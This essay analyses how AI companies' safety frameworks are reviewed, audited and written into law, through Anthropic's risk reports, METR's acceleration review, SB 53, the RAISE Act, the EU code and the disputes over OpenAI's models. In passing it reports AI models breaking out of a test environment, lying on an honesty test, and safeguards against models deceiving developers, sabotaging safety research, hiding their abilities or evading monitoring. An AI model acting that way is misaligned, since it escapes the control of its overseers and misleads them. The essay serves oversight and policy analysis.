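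### When nobody knows the right safeguards

Someone reviewing whether safeguards are adequate needs some idea of what adequate safeguards would be. Nobody has a very good idea of this for the most advanced models, and Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in detail which safeguards they will need. This suggests a better defence of following procedure than one based on a clean record alone.

A doctor who cannot identify a patient's illness does not know which drug is right, but she can test the patient's blood every day, ask a colleague for a second opinion and stop any drug that makes things worse. A hospital that checked whether she took these steps would be checking something important, because for now they are most of the treatment. Similarly, a framework for poorly understood risks might sensibly commit a company to letting outsiders examine its work, passing bad news to people who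 can act on it, and correcting its mistakes. Following the procedure would then be the best protection available.

Anthropic's policy requires the company to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and to explain in each report how its safeguards have changed since the last one. These commitments seem to have done some good. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also raised its estimate of the related risk from chemical and biological weapons, though to no more than "low". A former sceptic of these reports admits in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi) that he was wrong, because the company revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose.

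Outside reviewers have also prompted corrections. METR (2026) examined what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion on that subject. METR then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

The same examples show what such a process can lack. For eleven months, a reviewer who asked only whether Anthropic had classifiers would have learned, correctly, that it did. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of one of its risk assessments. That review may have found errors, but it is hardly independent, because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

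In the medical example, the doctor's plan protects the patient only if the blood test detects the problem, the colleague sees the full record and somebody can stop the drug. Commitments to outside review also vary in quality. A company could promise a monthly review by someone who sees nothing important, and keep that promise perfectly. So even with the case for procedure, someone still has to review the procedure's adequacy, judging whether it is likely to uncover mistakes and whether anyone will act on them.

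### The August risk report

A dispute over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research tested this kind of process. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace, which is the company's threshold for automated research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less confident. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that it would have been more informative to describe the figure as roughly two than as less than two.

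A reader told only that the figure was below two might have guessed 1.2, which would have put the threshold some way off. At 1.97, the company could already have crossed it without knowing. Anthropic could reply that 1.97 is less than two, and that readers mainly wanted to know which side of the threshold the company was on, but a figure so close to two leaves that uncertain.

A compliance reviewer would probably have found nothing wrong. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, less than six months after it introduced the requirement. No outside review was compulsory unless the Trust asked for one, because Anthropic had concluded that none of its models crossed the threshold. The policy says that risk reports should be "direct, candid, and informative", so a critic could argue that the report's wording fell short of the framework itself. But a reviewer checking only the main procedural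 commitments would be unlikely to consider that argument, because it concerns Anthropic's candour rather than its reliability.

METR could see the problem because it had the private report and knew enough to interpret the numbers. It also spent eleven weeks on a wider assessment of Anthropic's research, for which the company shared test scores for unreleased models and let METR interview about 15 key staff. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or three times the old rate would not be surprising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, records that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold. Anthropic announced within days that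 it had met the threshold.

This looks like a successful correction, but it is unclear how much of it was due to METR, because Anthropic had already planned to publish its own analysis. Rodriguez noted in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company had not yet said what it would do about the finding, only that it was considering the implications.

The review was also slow. METR published it 83 days after the risk report, when Anthropic already had internal models more capable than any the public had seen. If AI is accelerating research, a delay of that length matters more each year because the company can build more in the meantime.

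Outsiders also had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a serious reason, but it still leaves readers relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, so they have to ask O'Neill's questions about METR.

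METR does fairly well on honesty. It said where redactions affected its conclusions, admitted that its team was not unanimous, and did not endorse Anthropic's reasons for the redactions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to models. It therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it reviews, but much less than a firm that depends on their fees.

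METR's competence is harder for outsiders to assess. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that an unusually large training run might have caused a single jump in test scores, and that without it the published scores implied an acceleration of only about 1.4. METR's own analysis of the scores produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were the main part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted, but not METR's main reason for its conclusion. He may well be right, but readers can't check this without seeing the other evidence.

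Another review of the August report was done on even weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions while the company reviewed their text. But a veto makes even a favourable review less reassuring, because the public would not see the reviews that a company blocked. METR expected better terms in future.

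The episode partly supports the defence of procedure, because letting informed outsiders examine the evidence improved what the public knew when nobody could say exactly how dangerous the models were. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting METR to review the evidence, but its policy did not require this. It could have followed the policy exactly and published the same August report with no outside review.

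### Fuller audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would go well beyond compliance. Auditors would have secure access to non-public information. They would check whether a company's statements about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit over a limited period, and the highest involves continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

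Under this proposal, auditors could have examined Anthropic's statement that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two, whether or not the company had followed every procedure in writing it. They would also have had reason to ask whether the biological tests in the invented example were any good. Such audits could provide evidence about honesty and competence, which a compliance review reveals little about.

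METR's assessment of Anthropic was closer to this than to a compliance review, but it fell well short of the highest level. It lasted eleven weeks, Anthropic could refuse requests for information, and METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. McCandlish says Anthropic has separately committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Evaluators who were there all year could notice a misleading statement before it was published, and staff would find it harder to behave well only during a review. But the evaluators might grow too friendly with the people they were checking, or come to rely on them for explanations.

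With better access, auditors could establish how fast research was going or find that a safeguard had stopped working, but they would still have no agreed limit on acceptable risk to compare the danger with. The lack of a limit makes trust harder to justify than distrust. An auditor who finds an eleven-month gap in a safeguard can report a serious fault without knowing the exact chance of a catastrophe, but an auditor who finds no faults can't conclude that the chance is low enough. Financial auditors can at least apply accounting rules that their clients did not write. Auditors of AI companies have few such rules, and a company's own framework is often the most detailed standard they have.

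## Laws that require companies to follow their own frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks, so a company that breaks its framework may also be breaking the law. The act lets each company decide what its framework contains. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union has a more demanding code of practice.

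### What California requires

SB 53's main duties apply to large frontier developers. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, these are developers that build the most advanced models and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each company it covers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. The law does not set the thresholds, the standard a test must meet, the acceptable level of risk or a minimum amount of outside assessment.

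The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It doesn't need anyone's permission to make the change, and the law's wording seems to let a change take effect up to a month before the public sees it. Anthropic's own policy is stricter on this point, because it requires the company to publish a change by the day it takes effect.

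When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, with the results. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it follows its framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption covers only statements, so a company that misread its framework and failed to follow it could still be liable.

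California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The public now has an official who can hold a company to its published commitments, which it lacked when frameworks were voluntary. But a company can still release itself from a commitment by changing its framework first.

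### Whether New York and the EU set a minimum

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited companies from deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A company could have violated that rule while following its own framework exactly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December after agreeing with the legislature to drop the rule, and an amendment removed it in 2026. The text changed after pressure from the technology industry, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York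 Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. Neither New York's final law nor California's requires outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists the same ten subjects as California's law, but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. The act also gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules for carrying out the law and to consider further reporting requirements. The office might use this power to specify how much detail is enough. It is less clear that it could reject a fully described safeguard for being too weak.

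California has no equivalent office. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California's law relies on recommendations to the legislature. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires a state department to make these recommendations every year from 2027, but they concern how the law defines the models and companies it covers, not what a framework should contain.

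The EU comes closest to a minimum standard. Its AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. The European Commission's list of signatories, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission has said it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code.

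The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a company's framework to be "state-of-the-art". The framework must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and justify the claim that using these tiers keeps risk acceptable. The company must add a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities. It may go ahead with a model only if it has found the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must first take further measures, which may mean restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

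Under the code, a company must also assess its framework at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if there are grounds for concern. The assessment must cover whether the framework is appropriate for the risks and, as a separate question, whether the company has followed it. The company must record any failures to follow the framework and the reasons. The EU's AI Office receives the unredacted framework.

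| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company must follow its own framework | Yes | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, if it signs |
| Minimum for substance | None beyond a list of subjects | The same list, "in detail" | State-of-the-art framework, measurable tiers and a safety margin |
| Bar on going ahead when risk is unacceptable | No | No, removed by amendment in 2026 | Yes, but the company decides what is acceptable |

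The last entry is the code's main weakness. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, companies set their own level of acceptable risk, though they have to fix it in advance. "State-of-the-art" is also a relative standard. In the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have earned only about half the available marks. But every company scored well below that, so even a relative minimum could make a considerable difference if the AI Office enforced it.

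### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for such a model. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

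OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. The framework could be read as requiring these safeguards whenever OpenAI internally used a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it had meant them to apply only when the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had this.

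The case therefore depended heavily on what the framework meant. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model but reviewed the activity only afterwards. OpenAI concedes in the system card that this did not prevent harm adequately for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. If the requirement applied, OpenAI had probably not met it.

Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay that sets out the Midas Project's position, Gallagher writes that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any doubtful rule before releasing the model.

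OpenAI's reading raised a further difficulty because the company had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The system card also contains some evidence against that reading. It describes the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. This does not show that the model had crossed the autonomy threshold, since OpenAI had not said where the threshold was. But OpenAI was less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, yet it concluded that the model fell short on autonomy even though it could not measure autonomy reliably.

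If a law requires a company to follow its own framework, someone other than the company has to decide what the framework means. The EU code gives some guidance, because signatories agree to interpret the code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing risk. SB 53's section on frameworks has no such instruction, so a California court would have to decide how much weight to give a meaning that OpenAI explained only when it released the model.

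### The missing risk tiers

In May OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes three tiers of danger for each risk except manipulation, where the company calls its approach exploratory.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not assigned any of these tiers to the models it released afterwards. The tiers were missing from the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had published assessments of these models under the Preparedness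 Framework, and it said the newer document explained how its existing practices met specific legal requirements.

For cyberattacks, the omission may be little more than a missing label, because a reader could work out the tier. The legal document describes its third tier in almost the same words that the Preparedness Framework uses for Critical, and OpenAI had publicly rated Astra Critical.

Loss of control is a more serious omission. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it, so readers cannot use a rating in one document to work out the rating in the other. In the legal framework, a model reaches the second tier if it can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. After two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July, outsiders had good reason to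 ask whether GPT-6 Astra had reached that tier.

OpenAI could defend itself by pointing out that the document promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". But SB 53 separately requires a company to summarise the assessments made under its framework. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under that framework, it had to publish a summary, subject to permitted redactions. If it didn't, it would need to explain why an assessment was not appropriate or practicable for a model this capable. OpenAI could also argue that other tests in its reports covered the risk under a different name, and a regulator would then have to decide whether that was enough.

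### What regulators have done

In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Outsiders therefore can't infer from its silence that it has cleared OpenAI or that it is ignoring the complaints. Companies also learn less from the dispute, because a published decision on GPT-5.3-Codex would have shown them how much ambiguity the law allows.

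New York cannot enforce its law until January. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a month later. The AI Office may be better placed than the public to judge OpenAI's conduct, because OpenAI's website has only a summary of the legal framework that the company keeps for the EU.

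### Why the laws may reward modest promises

Under SB 53, a company risks a penalty for breaking its framework but not for writing an undemanding one, so the easiest way to avoid violations may be to promise less. Suppose a company releases ten models a year and promises to run a particular test on each one before release. If it fails to do so for one model in ten and regulators catch half of these failures, it can expect an average of one penalty every two years. If it promises the test only "where appropriate", it can expect almost none.

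The fines are small for companies of this size. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in spring 2026, so a $1 million fine would have equaled about 26 minutes of revenue. A company will not keep a promise that costs it tens of millions of dollars in delays just to avoid a fine that small. But the fine may still lead the company to word the promise vaguely, because doing so costs almost nothing and also protects it from the bad publicity of an official finding.

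Companies already look worse when their promises are precise, because apparent breaches are easier to point out. In August 2025 xAI published a framework in which it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but anyone could see that the score was above it. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on one reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google at first said that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later that it had carried out more. Critics had a much harder time showing a breach, because Google could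 dispute what counted as meaningful.

The objection doesn't prove that the laws make frameworks weaker overall. Companies that promise too little get poor grades from reviewers, and lawmakers may decide that stricter rules are necessary. But these pressures existed before SB 53, and the law added a reason to avoid promising too much.

### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a legal document separate from their main safety policy, as one would expect if the objection is right. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and objects that its risk tiers come with no binding safeguards. On this view, the law enforces a vague document instead of the detailed policy.

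The companies give a different explanation. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of what best practice should be, even where this exceeds or differs from legal requirements. OpenAI likewise says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further than the law. According to its legal document, the two documents define catastrophic risk differently. The Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people, while the legal document includes incidents that kill more than 50. The companies' legal documents also cover subjects that their main policies treat differently or leave out, such as harmful manipulation.

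These are reasonable grounds for having two documents. A company that had to defend every sentence of its main policy in court might remove the most ambitious parts, so having two documents may have preserved those commitments. But anyone who makes this defence accepts much of the objection, because the defence depends on legal liability making companies more cautious about what they promise.

The timing is only limited evidence that the law led Anthropic to weaken its main policy. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But by then it had a separate document for legal compliance, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision since early 2025, before SB 53 became law. There is better evidence that the law led companies to write modest legal documents than that it led them to weaken their main policies.

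The separation affects what the law can enforce. In February, critics treated a breach of the Preparedness Framework as a breach of SB 53. Nolan reported that in July safety experts again questioned whether OpenAI had put its safeguards against misalignment in place. By then OpenAI had designated the other document as its framework under SB 53, so breaching the Preparedness Framework would no longer automatically breach the law. The company could still be liable if it misled the public about how it managed catastrophic risk, which gives the main policies some indirect protection.

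### The case for requiring honesty first

Even a law with no minimum standard can make frameworks more informative. Without SB 53, a reader comparing two companies' frameworks cannot be sure that either company follows its own. If the law deters false statements, differences between frameworks are more likely to reflect differences in conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares five companies' frameworks with the EU code, subject by subject. Such comparisons are more useful when companies have a legal duty to follow what they wrote. Customers, employees and lawmakers could then put pressure on the companies with the weakest frameworks.

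This works only if the frameworks are specific enough to compare. A reader learns little from two companies that both promise "appropriate" safeguards, even if both are honest.

Leaving the content to companies also has advantages. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead. A test fixed in law could soon be useless, and companies would still have to run it. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but doubts that companies should either, and points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it.

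Supporters also hope weak laws will lead to stronger ones. Companies now have to keep records, track changes to their frameworks and report to officials, and they could use the same staff and systems to meet stricter requirements later. But New York's legislators, who had the first chance to build on California's law, mostly copied it and removed their own ban on unreasonably risky models. The federal government may also prevent states from going further. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

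### What happened when factories had to write plans

Lawmakers have used this approach in other industries. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguished it from two better-known kinds of rule. A regulator can tell a factory what equipment to install, or set a pollution limit and let the factory decide how to meet it. Under management-based regulation, the regulator instead requires the factory to study its own risks and plan how to reduce them. Food producers, for example, have to identify where contamination could occur and set up checks there.

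Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach made most sense when companies differ too much for a single technical rule and the regulator cannot easily measure the results. Both conditions apply to AI. But a regulator that can't measure results will also struggle to tell a good plan from one that only looks good, and a company whose interests differ from the public's may take advantage of this.

Lori Bennear tested the approach in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Fourteen American states had required manufacturers to write plans for preventing pollution. She compared how releases of toxic chemicals changed at about 31,000 plants, some in states with these laws and some in states without them. Releases fell by roughly 30% more where plants had to plan, although the effect faded after about six years. Plants reported their own releases, and states that pass such laws may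 differ from others in ways that also reduce pollution, so the laws may not explain the whole difference.

The states generally required plants to write the plans but not to carry them out. If the laws caused the improvement, they did so largely by making managers examine their processes and so find changes worth making, perhaps because wasted chemicals cost money. This supports SB 53's requirement that companies write a framework more than its requirement that they follow it. The fading effect suggests that plants made the easy improvements first.

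AI companies have less to gain than factories from what such a plan reveals. A factory that wastes less solvent saves money straight away, while an AI company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model may face an expensive delay. The legal duty to follow the framework then matters more, because the company's own interests no longer lead it to act on the discovery. But the duty helps only if the framework specifies what the company must do next.

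### What the laws assume about adherence

SB 53 would penalise two of the five imaginary companies described earlier: the one that skips a safeguard in a demanding framework, and the one that has no framework, even though it is as safe as any of the others. It would not penalise the company that follows an undemanding framework and does little else, so the penalties would not match how dangerous the companies are.

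SB 53 makes more sense as a law about information. It allows a company to abandon almost any commitment if the company publishes the change and gives a reason, so it gives little weight to consistency for its own sake. It rests mainly on the assumption that people can make better decisions about AI companies if they can rely on what those companies publish. New York's legislators stated a similar aim, writing that they intended to create more transparency and that safety would depend "in part" on developers taking due care.

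The EU code rests on the stronger assumption that following a framework is worth enforcing because the framework has to meet a standard. If companies can meet that standard with an undemanding definition of acceptable risk, the code will in practice be much closer to the American laws than its text suggests.
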